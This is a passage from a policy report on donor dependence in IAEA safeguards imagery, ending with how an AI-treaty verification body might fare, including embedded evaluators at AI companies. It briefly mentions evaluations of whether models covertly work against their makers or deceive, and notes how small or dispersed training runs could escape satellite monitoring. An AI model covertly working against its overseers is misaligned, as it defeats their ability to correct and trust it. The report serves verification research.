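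Andersson also expected staff numbers to be the main limit on the unit's output, so putting analysts on the regular budget might reduce dependence more than buying images would. At the €173,000 a year that Canada paid for its expert, five permanent analysts would cost about €0.9 million a year. Software costs more. MOSAIC, the overhaul of the safeguards computer system, averaged about €10 million a year. With the images, the total is between €16 million and €17 million a year. Dues already cover part of all three, so this is an upper estimate, but it is close to the 3.8 per cent budget rise that member states refused for 2026.

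If the budget stays frozen, the agency can pay for these things only by dropping others, such as new detectors, and asking donors to fund them. The swap may still be worthwhile, because a donor who pays for a detector has less opportunity to influence a finding than one who pays for an analyst. It would not stop members from paying their dues late.

### Pooling donors' money

Donors could pay into a common fund without earmarks, which the Secretariat would spend on the needs it ranked highest. Donors could no longer favour tasks that concern their adversaries, but they could still stop paying. The fund would also rely on the United States as heavily as cash gifts do now.

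Limiting each donor's share would reduce dependence on any one government, but it would also reduce funding. Governments other than the United States gave safeguards about $9.8 million in cash in 2022. If no donor had been allowed to give more than a quarter of the total, the United States could have given only about $3.3 million, and the total would have fallen from $27.4 million to $13.1 million. Donors might also give less if they couldn't earmark their contributions. The American rules, for example, favour American goods and experts, while a common fund could spend the money anywhere.

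The UN's space office, UNOOSA, has proposed a central office to negotiate satellite image licences that several organisations could share. According to its proposal, *The Inter-Agency Secretariat on the Procurement of Earth Observation Imagery*, more than 20 UN bodies, including the IAEA, spend over $8 million a year on images. A fund that the participating organisations all paid into would gradually replace donors' money. The project would cost about $2 million a year for three years, with a launch planned for 2027.

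UNOOSA expects savings of at least $20 million to $30 million a year, which is more than the spending figure of $8 million. The spending figure comes from only about eight of the organisations, and the savings include those of member states, which may partly explain the difference.

Besides saving money, sharing images would let IAEA analysts study a picture that another organisation had ordered to monitor crops, without revealing their interest in a building at the edge of the field. If the agency ordered new images through a central office, however, more people would learn which sites it was watching. It would probably do best to use the pool for existing images and order sensitive ones itself.

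### Lasting donors and company money

The IAEA's own plan is SGPartnerships, which it announced in its January 2026 priorities. The agency intends to ask governments for sustained funding in particular areas, such as training or laboratories, and to find new donors, including companies. It is considering a fund for innovation projects, to which companies would contribute money, services and equipment as part of their corporate social responsibility work.

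Sustained funding would make planning easier. But the agency advertises to donors that they need not make annual commitments, and it could not easily hold a government to a promise of several years' funding. Congress, for example, decides on American funding each year. Long commitments could also increase dependence, because a government that had paid for most of the training for a decade would be harder to replace than one that had paid for a single course. The agency could reduce this risk by finding at least two donors for each area.

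Company money would make the agency less reliant on a few governments but would create new conflicts of interest. The companies with most reason to give are probably those that the agency inspects or buys from. For example, working out how to safeguard small modular reactors is one of the agency's top priorities, and a firm that builds them would like inspections to be cheap and to disrupt operations as little as possible. A satellite company might offer free images in the hope of a contract, and a software company might give away a program that the agency then comes to depend on. Many of these companies would be American, and some sell mainly to the US government, so Washington could still influence them.

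The agency's existing tests for voluntary money cover the purpose and conditions of a gift but not the giver's own interests. The agency could refuse gifts from any company that runs a facility under safeguards, or that supplies the agency or is bidding to do so. It could also accept only cash, which creates no reliance on a particular product. Such strict rules would exclude many of the most likely givers, so the fund might stay small.

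### Buying from several countries

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, advised in 1995 that an international organisation should preferably get images from several sources or from an international satellite agency. Jasani, Richter and colleagues quote him in *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*. They believe the IAEA could have used French and Russian commercial images in 1993 to support its request to inspect the two sites at Yongbyon. French satellites of the time could not show details smaller than about ten metres across, so their images would have been a weak substitute for American intelligence pictures.

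Andersson's budget already assumed a mixture of French, Indian, American, Canadian and Russian images, bought through a few dealers who would choose from all the available satellites and bear the risk of cloudy weather. Using dealers would add about 30 per cent to the price of the images but save the analysts' time. A dealer can also hide the customer's identity from the satellite operators. Andersson recommended that only a few of a supplier's staff know whom the images were for.

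A second supplier of satellite images protects the agency well only if the same political pressure does not affect both. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of withholding images in a crisis. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If the second also withholds them half the time when the first does, perhaps because their governments are allies, the chance is 5 per cent. Adding another American company would therefore help much less than adding a company in a country with a different foreign policy.

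Buying satellite images abroad would not stop Washington from making informal requests to American companies. But each good foreign competitor narrows the range of images that Washington can formally restrict through shutter control.

### Free public satellites

The agency can use free images from the European Union's Copernicus Sentinel satellites without relying on a donor or placing an order that would reveal its interests. It would pay only for storage, processing and analysts' time. Its January 2026 priorities include better use of open data from radar and heat-sensing satellites.

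The main drawback of Sentinel-2's free images is their low resolution. The sharpest have pixels ten metres across, so a lorry eight metres long is smaller than one pixel. A square building 100 metres on each side covers 100 pixels, compared with 62,500 in a commercial image with 0.4-metre pixels. The free images are good enough to show that somebody has cleared ground or put up a large building, and the agency can then buy a sharper image of that place. The agency would depend less on commercial archives to detect change, but it would still need companies for detailed images.

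The European Commission, which runs the Copernicus satellite programme, is also a donor to safeguards and carries out its own nuclear inspections. It has much less reason than a government at war to withhold images, but the IAEA would have no say if it did.

### Checking a donated image

An image from a government or company needs more checking than one the agency has ordered. Andersson lists three ways to falsify an image: changing the pixels to remove an object, shifting an object's position, and giving a false date.

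The analyst should start by asking for the original file, since a printout or a slide lacks most of the evidence. The file's metadata, the information stored with the picture, should include the satellite, the time, the viewing angle and the coordinates. The analyst can compare these with the company's catalogue and the satellite's published orbit to see whether the satellite could have photographed the place at that time. But metadata are easy to edit, so the analyst also has to check that they match the picture itself.

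Shadows help to test the date. At noon, when the sun is highest, its angle above the horizon at a place north of the tropics is:

sun's angle = 90° − latitude + declination

The declination is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead that day. It is 0° at the March equinox and −23.4° at the December solstice. On flat ground, the length of a shadow is then:

shadow length = height of the object ÷ tan(sun's angle)

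A 20-metre chimney at 33° north, roughly the latitude of Isfahan, casts a 13-metre shadow at noon on the March equinox, when the sun is 57° above the horizon, and a 30-metre shadow at noon on the December solstice, when the sun is at 33.6°. In an image with 0.4-metre pixels the shadows would span about 32 and 75 pixels, so a December image with a March date would stand out. If the analyst knows the chimney's height, a one-pixel error in measuring the March shadow would shift the estimated date by only about two days.

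Satellites seldom pass over at noon, so the analyst uses the time in the metadata and a longer version of the same formula. The direction of the shadow also changes during the day, so the analyst can use it to check the hour. All the shadows in a picture should be consistent, and one that isn't may belong to an object that somebody has pasted in.

This method cannot detect every misdated picture. The sun follows almost the same path on 20 February as on 22 October, and shadows are practically identical from one year to the next, so a five-year-old picture with the right day and month would pass.

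The strongest check is a second image, taken by another company's satellite at about the same time. Andersson expected it to reveal all three kinds of falsification, and recommended it for a sample of images to limit the cost. At the roughly $300 that journalists paid per image in 2026, it would now cost only about $39,000 to match all 130 images that donors gave the agency after the Fukushima accident.

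Andersson also proposed surprise visits to suppliers, during which the agency's staff would reprocess the raw data and compare the results. A company might accept this in a contract, but an intelligence service almost certainly would not.

### When a genuine image misleads

None of these checks helps if a donor chooses real images to mislead. Suppose a government photographs a rival's warehouse every day for 200 days, sees lorries on five of those days, and gives the IAEA only those five pictures. Each has the right date, the right shadows and a matching image from another company, but together they make a quiet warehouse look busy.

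The agency could ask for all 200 pictures, though the government might refuse. It could also buy 30 pictures of its own, taken on randomly chosen days. On average, fewer than one of these would show lorries, compared with 15 if lorries came every other day. The agency could order pictures of future days, but it could buy pictures of past days only if a company had photographed the place often enough.

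A government can also mislead by its choice of site, and more pictures of that site won't correct this. A better defence is to examine similar sites in different countries over the same period. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, a study paid for by the British government, examined the North Korean, American, Russian and Chinese nuclear test sites in this way. From July 2023 to March 2024, its analysts found maintenance at all four sites but no sign that any was being prepared for an imminent test.

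Satellite images can leave much uncertain even when nobody has chosen them to mislead. In the same study, the analysts could not rule out very small nuclear experiments, because from above these look much like tests of ordinary explosives in the same tunnels. They concluded that much of the activity they saw had several possible explanations.

### Mixed reviews and a public register

Two analysts of different nationalities could read each important image separately, without knowing who supplied it, and then compare their conclusions. The agency would record any disagreement for the state evaluation group. Based on Andersson's figures, a four-person unit would need two more people to review everything if the second reading took half as long as the first. Reviewing only donated images and a random sample of the rest would take much less staff time.

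Review by analysts from different countries would catch some errors and make it harder for a state to dismiss a finding as the work of its enemies. It would be less useful against shared assumptions, since the analysts may have taken the same donor-funded courses. They would also still be limited to the images the agency had.

A public register of gifts would cover what the reviewers cannot see. It would list each gift's donor, value and purpose, the region it concerned, and whether the donor first suggested it. Outsiders could then notice if ten gifts all concerned the same three countries. The register would have to omit the names of sites, and donors would have to put a value on help in kind, which the IAEA does not track. The register would cost little and would mainly help the agency to be seen as impartial. It would not make the agency less dependent, and it could not list information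 that governments withheld.

### France's plan for a satellite agency

In May 1978, before the IAEA had an imagery unit, France's president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to the United Nations. The agency would have its own satellites and use them to check disarmament agreements and investigate disputes on behalf of everyone. The French government noted in a memorandum that only two countries could then observe any place they chose.

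It would have grown in three stages. Dorn (1987), in *Peacekeeping Satellites*, reports the costs that a UN expert group estimated, in 1980 prices:

| Stage | What the agency would have | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A centre for processing images from states' satellites | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any charge for images |
| 2 | Ten ground stations receiving images directly from those satellites | $60–80 million to build |
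| 3 | Three satellites of its own | About $1 billion |

A single satellite able to take close-up pictures would have cost $1.5 billion over ten years, including research and facilities. That averages $150 million a year, well above the $87 million the IAEA's whole safeguards department spent in 1996, even before adjusting for inflation. The experts pointed out that the proposed agency would still cost far less than 1 per cent of the world's spending on arms.

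The plan would still have relied partly on donors at the start. Its funding would have come from compulsory dues, voluntary contributions and fees for services, and the voluntary contributions could have included images from states with satellites. The agency would have had its own source of images only in the third stage. The expert group's preliminary report, *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (United Nations, 1979), called independence an essential guarantee of objective analysis.

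In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to none for a preliminary study of an international satellite monitoring agency, but the United States and the Soviet Union abstained. The United Nations' full report, *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), did not persuade them. When France asked for practical next steps in 1982, the Assembly voted 126 to 9 in favour, with the Soviet Union now opposed and the United States still abstaining. In 1983 the Secretary-General reported that it was up to the Assembly to choose a process and a legal framework, and the Assembly had taken the plan no further by the time Dorn wrote.

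The Americans objected that the plan was expensive, that members would struggle to agree on who controlled the images, and that interpreting them required other intelligence. The Soviet government objected to monitoring that was not tied to disarmament. According to Dorn, several smaller countries that liked the idea also worried about its cost and wanted the superpowers to take part.

Cost probably mattered less than the superpowers' wish to keep their advantage. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA at the time, later called American opposition a mistake, explaining that "we wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather". Because the first stage relied on other states' satellites, the agency could hardly begin without the superpowers, which had the most to lose from it. It would also have needed the consent of any state it investigated unless the Security Council acted, and both superpowers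 had a veto there.

Companies now sell much of what France wanted the third stage to provide. The main advantage of an IAEA satellite today would be that no government or company could withhold its images, but the agency would still need a country to launch it and grant it radio frequencies.

### A network paid for by dues

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has come closer to France's ideal with a different technology. Its worldwide network of stations monitors the ground, sea and air for sound and vibrations from nuclear explosions, and samples the air for radioactive traces. The treaty has not entered into force, but the states that signed it already pay for the network through compulsory dues.

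The stations record continuously, so no donor decides which events the organisation hears about. Signatories can also obtain the data and check the findings themselves. The network therefore avoids the problem of the five genuine but misleading pictures while every station is working. A host country can still interfere. In August 2019 several Russian stations stopped sending data after an explosion at a Russian weapons test range.

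The CTBTO has had money trouble despite its compulsory dues. In late 2025 its members froze the budget for 2026–2027 without allowing for inflation, as the IAEA's members did. In its annual report for 2025, CTBTO (2026) thanked states for voluntary contributions and called their support "increasingly critical". A budget freeze can make even an organisation designed to be funded by dues more dependent on donors.

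Some members also pay late. CTBTO's weekly *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that France, Germany and Japan had paid that year's dues in full by 26 July, but China had not. It is unclear whether late payment has interrupted CTBTO's monitoring so far. At the UN itself, members owed nearly $1.6 billion by December 2025, and the Secretary-General warned that late payment was hampering its work, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025).

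## Whether an AI verification body would face the same dependence

No international body checks whether states or companies comply with an agreement on artificial intelligence. Researchers have designed several such bodies, and they cite the IAEA as a model more often than any other institution, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A body modelled on the IAEA might also rely on donors.

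An AI verification body would probably start with computing power. Companies train AI models, the programs behind chatbots, by using specialised chips to adjust them over a vast number of arithmetic operations until they perform well. The largest training runs use many thousands of chips in data centres. An agreement could limit the size of these runs or require safety tests, so the body would have to know where the chips are, what they are doing and what the models can do.

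### What the proposals provide for

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI far smarter than people could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern a technical body that does the daily work.

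The draft covers the source of the money in one sentence. Compulsory contributions from council members would fund the regular budget, so at first two governments would pay for everything. They would set each other's shares and adopt the budget by consensus, so either could block it. If each owed half and one stopped paying, the body would run out of cash at the end of June, assuming the other paid in full in January and spending was even through the year. That is three months sooner than the IAEA would run out without American dues. The draft's funding article does not cover late payment or voluntary gifts, although both have caused the IAEA trouble.

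The American and Chinese governments would also supply inspectors and auditors. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present at every training run that needed approval, and either side could refuse. The auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, are agency staff who may not take instructions from any government.

The technical body would rely mainly on evidence that governments' intelligence services chose to share. Scher and colleagues thought that giving it its own intelligence service would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments would already have strong reasons to watch each other. The body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. An inspection of a suspicious site would need the council's consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection in California. The IAEA's Board, by contrast,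 can find a state non-compliant by majority vote.

This design is not meant to be independent of its main suppliers. It is closer to the Cold War arms treaties, in which each side verified the other, with a shared office added. Scher and colleagues defend it as realistic, since no agreement would work without both countries and neither would trust a verdict it couldn't check. That is a good argument for letting the two governments verify each other, but a weaker one for letting them control everyone else, because members outside the council would have to accept the rules without a veto.

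Other proposals would develop the body gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an International AI Agency that might grow out of summits and the existing network of government AI institutes. The agency would test inspections only at the largest data centres, perhaps by checking randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering, to limit the trade secrets inspectors saw. According to the paper, the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on each side's own satellites, partly because the Soviet Union objected to inspections. An AI agreement could begin this way, with governments as the only source of evidence.

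*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes chips that would certify that their owners were following the rules, with a multilateral body auditing disputed cases. The body would need fewer visits and rely less on companies' word, but it would depend on the few firms that design and make such chips. The paper also notes that governments, not the IAEA, apply export controls on nuclear goods, and that a body for AI would similarly need governments to control the trade in chips.

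Proposals for checking companies cover funding in more detail. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that AI companies should pay for verification because they create the risk and earn the profit, just as drug companies pay for the testing of their drugs. They would pay into a common fund on a sliding scale and could not choose their evaluator or influence the result. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for the board that oversees company auditors.

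*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a smaller organisation that would judge companies' answers about who controls them, but would not test models. A levy on AI laboratories and large investors would fund it through a pooled account run at arm's length. The organisation would need two years of funding in place before publishing its first judgement, and would have to publish a yearly statement of its funding and mistakes.

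Neither plan has an obvious international equivalent. A national government can make companies pay a levy and punish those that refuse. An international body would have to ask governments to do this on its behalf. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an "IAEA for AI" would, like the IAEA, operate only with states' consent.

The closest thing to an international secretariat for AI already relies on one government. The UK AI Security Institute is the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by experts from many countries. This reliance matters much less than it would for a verification body, because the report reviews research and contains no accusations that anyone has broken an agreement. But the IAEA's support programmes began the same way, with one willing government supplying something that the others also wanted.

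### What the body would need, and from whom

| Need | Who holds it | Nearest IAEA equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Governments, and AI companies if they paid a levy | Dues and voluntary contributions |
| Specialists | Mostly AI companies, with some in government institutes and nonprofits | Experts from national nuclear laboratories |
| Computing power for tests | AI and cloud companies, and some governments | The agency's laboratories and those of member states |
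| Images of data centres | Satellite companies and governments | The same |
| Records of chip sales | Chip designers, manufacturers and dealers | States' accounts of nuclear material |
| Access to models and training records | The companies that built them | Access to nuclear facilities |

Money is probably the easiest of these to find. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. A 1 per cent levy would raise about $310 per chip, so sales of about 600,000 chips would raise the $188 million that IAEA safeguards received from dues and donors in 2022. The industry buys more chips than that in a year. Governments would still have to collect the levy and pass it on, and a government that disliked a finding could be slow to do so.

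Specialists would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they quote the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people to spend a very large computing budget on a leading model. Nearly all the people who know how to inspect such work are therefore employed by companies the body would inspect. It could hire people who had left, but they would often own shares in their old employer or hope to return. The companies also pay much more than an international organisation could.

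The nuclear comparison may be most misleading about expertise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that nuclear inspectors need not be as capable as the people they inspect, because anyone with the right training can count centrifuges or measure isotopes. Someone judging what an AI model can do has no physical quantity to measure and may need tools as capable as the model. The most capable tools are other AI models, so a verification body might have to use one inspected company's product to examine another's.

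The argument applies less to computing power, which is physical. Inspectors can count chips, seal racks and read electricity meters without understanding the model. A body that verified only limits on training would therefore depend less on the companies' expertise than one that had to judge whether a finished model was dangerous.

The body would need Taiwan's help to get records of chip sales, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. China claims Taiwan as its own territory. The IAEA already applies safeguards there through a three-way arrangement with the United States and Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, which would give the United States a role in obtaining the records that mattered most to China. The records would be unusually easy to check, though, because few companies make the most advanced chips. The body could compare what a factory shipped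 with what the buyers declared, which is not possible with a secret uranium mine.

### What images of a data centre can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using satellite, aerial and infrared images to find hidden data centres. Analysts would combine them with suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts, and inspectors would then visit suspicious sites.

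Epoch AI, a research group, already tracks the largest known data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. The images can show land clearing, the size of the halls, substations and generators. Cooling equipment is especially useful, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat that has to leave the building.

If analysts count 100 cooling units on a roof, each able to remove one megawatt of heat, and assume that a fifth are spares, they can estimate that the building can run about 80 megawatts of equipment. An H100 chip uses about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly 1.4 including its share of the building's other power use, so the building could run about 57,000 of them. At full speed, these chips would take about five hours to perform the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty bans.

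Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new AI model or answering users' questions with an old one, because the same chips can do both and both heat the building. A thermal image might show that the data centre is running, but analysts, much like those who saw lorries at Isfahan, would need somebody inside to find out what was happening.

Small sites are a bigger problem. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 390 of them could perform 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at full speed. Real training runs get less out of their chips and might need a thousand or more. The 390 chips would need only about half a megawatt, which an ordinary factory might use, and no satellite would pick out the building. The treaty would allow at most 16 H100s together outside monitored sites, a limit that could be enforced only through sales records, informants or inspections.

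The threshold would also become easier to reach in secret. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as methods improve. After two years at that rate, 43 chips could match what 390 can do now. This is one reason their treaty restricts research as well as chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that spreading training over many small sites could make verification much harder.

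For large sites, however, the body would need images less urgently than the IAEA does, because a data centre takes many months to build and cannot be moved. A delay like the 14 days Planet imposed on its pictures of Iran could hide a convoy but would make little difference to an analyst watching a new hall go up. Free Sentinel-2 images would be enough to notice the building, since a hall 300 metres by 100 covers about 300 pixels. The body would need sharper commercial images to count the cooling units, but it could wait for them or buy them from another country.

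### How evaluators work inside AI companies

Outside evaluators already examine AI companies' work, with the companies' permission. The best known is METR, a California nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. Until recently, such groups mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing then is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release.

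Companies could also control what evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI required that its communications and legal staff review and approve METR's account before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the account.

In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies promised outsiders more access. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions.

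METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major assessment under this arrangement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broad conclusions about risk. Anthropic's power to redact was narrow, but the company used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers that there were redactions and which of its conclusions depended on them.

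Anthropic's risk report had a similar gap between its public and private versions. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the company had plausibly exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Somebody who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect that they had.

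In May METR (2026) had also found fault with an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that one of its models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had to ask Anthropic for much of its information. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft internal review, the company's replies to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of the report.

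METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. In the Syria case, the IAEA could similarly use its own samples and observations to check what governments had told it. An evaluator that can run its own tests can find grounds to disagree with a company, or better reasons to agree than the company gave.

For the August report, METR used figures that appeared only in the private version. It calculated, according to Brinsa, that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Access to the private figures let METR correct the public picture, but METR could not know what it hadn't been shown. The IAEA has the same problem when a government chooses which satellite images to share.

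OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November 2026:

| Evaluator | Terms | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their makers, and whether anybody would notice |
| METR | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training, and its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests detect things like deception |
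| Goodfire | Researchers on site | What happens inside models during training |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to publicly explain the limits the company placed on the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar commitment to publish, for a much shorter visit.

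*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. An IAEA inspector who needed Iran's written confirmation before reporting an interview would be in a weak position, though the right to report a refusal would help.

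Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the scheme and the choice of evaluators but argued that the scheme fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying one of the four evaluators, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but an evaluator whose owners might one day sell to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

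### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations. It has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing power and access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, so taxpayers fund it. Neither depends on a company for its basic income. However, an institute that belongs to one government would have trouble convincing others that it was impartial, and a nonprofit's donors can lose interest.

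The newsletter writer Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's independence is weak even without company money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for accountants. Gyges also calls METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

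METR's record partly answers this concern, since an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have publicised a miscounted survey. Its continued access is less secure, because Anthropic would break a public promise but no law or treaty if it sent the six people home. Iran was bound by a legal agreement when it kept inspectors out, and the Board eventually reported it to the Security Council.

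Anthropic says evaluators need, among other things, to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The METR team meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because it works at Anthropic's premises on Anthropic's equipment and can see the internal records only as long as the company lets it.

### How far the dependence would be the same

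The claim that an AI verification body would be as dependent as the IAEA assumes that a few suppliers would provide most of what it needed. Under the draft treaty, it would rely mainly on two, the United States and China. They would provide all of its money at first, as well as the inspectors who approve training and much of the intelligence. Companies in the two countries also build most of the leading models. By comparison, the IAEA gets about a quarter of its dues from the United States and safeguards help from 24 support programmes.

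The claim also assumes that withdrawal would do serious harm and that no replacement would come soon, the same tests that applied to American support for safeguards. How well these assumptions hold varies greatly by resource. A levy or another government could replace lost money, and several countries sell satellite images. Chip records would be harder to replace, but a buyer's records could partly substitute for a seller's. Only the company can supply its unreleased models and training records. Without them, the body would lose what it was meant to inspect, much as the IAEA did at Iran's damaged plants.

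An AI verification body would be more dependent because it would have fewer physical traces to find. IAEA inspectors in Syria and Iran found uranium particles at sites the governments had bulldozed or cleaned, but deleting a training log leaves no comparable residue. A sealed meter or a chip that keeps its own record could provide a substitute, but somebody would have to install it before the violation, and the companies or governments under inspection would have to agree.

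The two cases differ most in the suppliers' interest in the findings. The main worry about the IAEA is that donors steer its attention towards their adversaries. The United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no duty under the NPT to accept safeguards itself. In AI, the largest suppliers would be the parties with the most to hide, so the greater danger is that they would steer attention away from themselves. They could easily obstruct an inspection by refusing a request for help, whereas a refusal only slows the IAEA down.

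Rivalry between the United States and China would give the body some protection. Each would be keen to expose the other's cheating, so the body would receive tips about both of its largest suppliers, whereas the IAEA rarely gets tips about its main donor's friends. The rivalry would not help when the two governments wanted the same thing, such as strict limits on a third country's research or lenient treatment of their own military projects. It would also not help against a company protected by its government, unless a rival's spies found out or an employee reported it. The draft treaty tries to encourage such reports by protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum.

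The founders could still avoid several of the IAEA's problems, because funding rules are much easier to set before there are budgets to defend. They could forbid earmarking, require the body to employ its own analysts, and build a reserve. If one of two equal contributors stopped paying, a reserve equal to two years' spending would cover the missing half for four years. For a body the size of the IAEA's verification programme, that would mean collecting about €340 million in advance.

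Governments that refuse to adjust the IAEA's budget for inflation might not agree to a large one-time payment for an AI verification body. But they might find it easier to pay once, while they are enthusiastic about a new treaty, than to raise an old budget every year. Even good funding rules cannot make governments pay on time, as the test-ban and chemical weapons organisations have found, and inspectors would also need access to AI models, which funding rules cannot give them.

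### The case for accepting companies' and governments' help

Defenders of voluntary support can point out that the alternative today is no outside scrutiny, because no treaty authorises inspectors. METR could criticise Anthropic only because the company gave it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. No redaction affected the report's conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Redaction therefore does not always keep important information from readers, and declaring it lets them judge each case.

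Some information should also stay secret. Details of how a company made its models more capable could help a less careful developer do the same, just as a detailed account of a centrifuge could help somebody build one. The IAEA withholds a great deal for this reason. But the IAEA decides what to leave out of its own reports, whereas Anthropic decides what to remove from METR's. Even a company acting in good faith may find it hard to tell dangerous information about its own work from embarrassing information.

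An AI body could deal with this by showing the full evidence in private to a few people the company had not chosen, as the IAEA did when it showed its Board the Yongbyon pictures. Governments could then see evidence withheld from the public. But this would also reveal a company's secrets to the governments of its foreign competitors, so the American and Chinese companies would fight the idea hard.

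An AI verification body could more easily justify taking money from the companies it inspects than letting them control its evidence. If companies must pay a fixed levy and cannot choose their inspectors, their payments are more like membership dues than donations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. A levy could provide the resources, but laws would have to secure access and give the findings weight.

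Early dependence on outside help might be useful if it had an end date. American laboratories gave the IAEA much of its early inspection technology. Evaluators now working inside AI companies are working out how to search training records, test monitoring systems and report on evidence they cannot publish, and a future body would need these skills. Safeguards support began as a five-year programme and is still running after almost fifty years, so an AI body's founding agreement should set a date for its own staff to take over.
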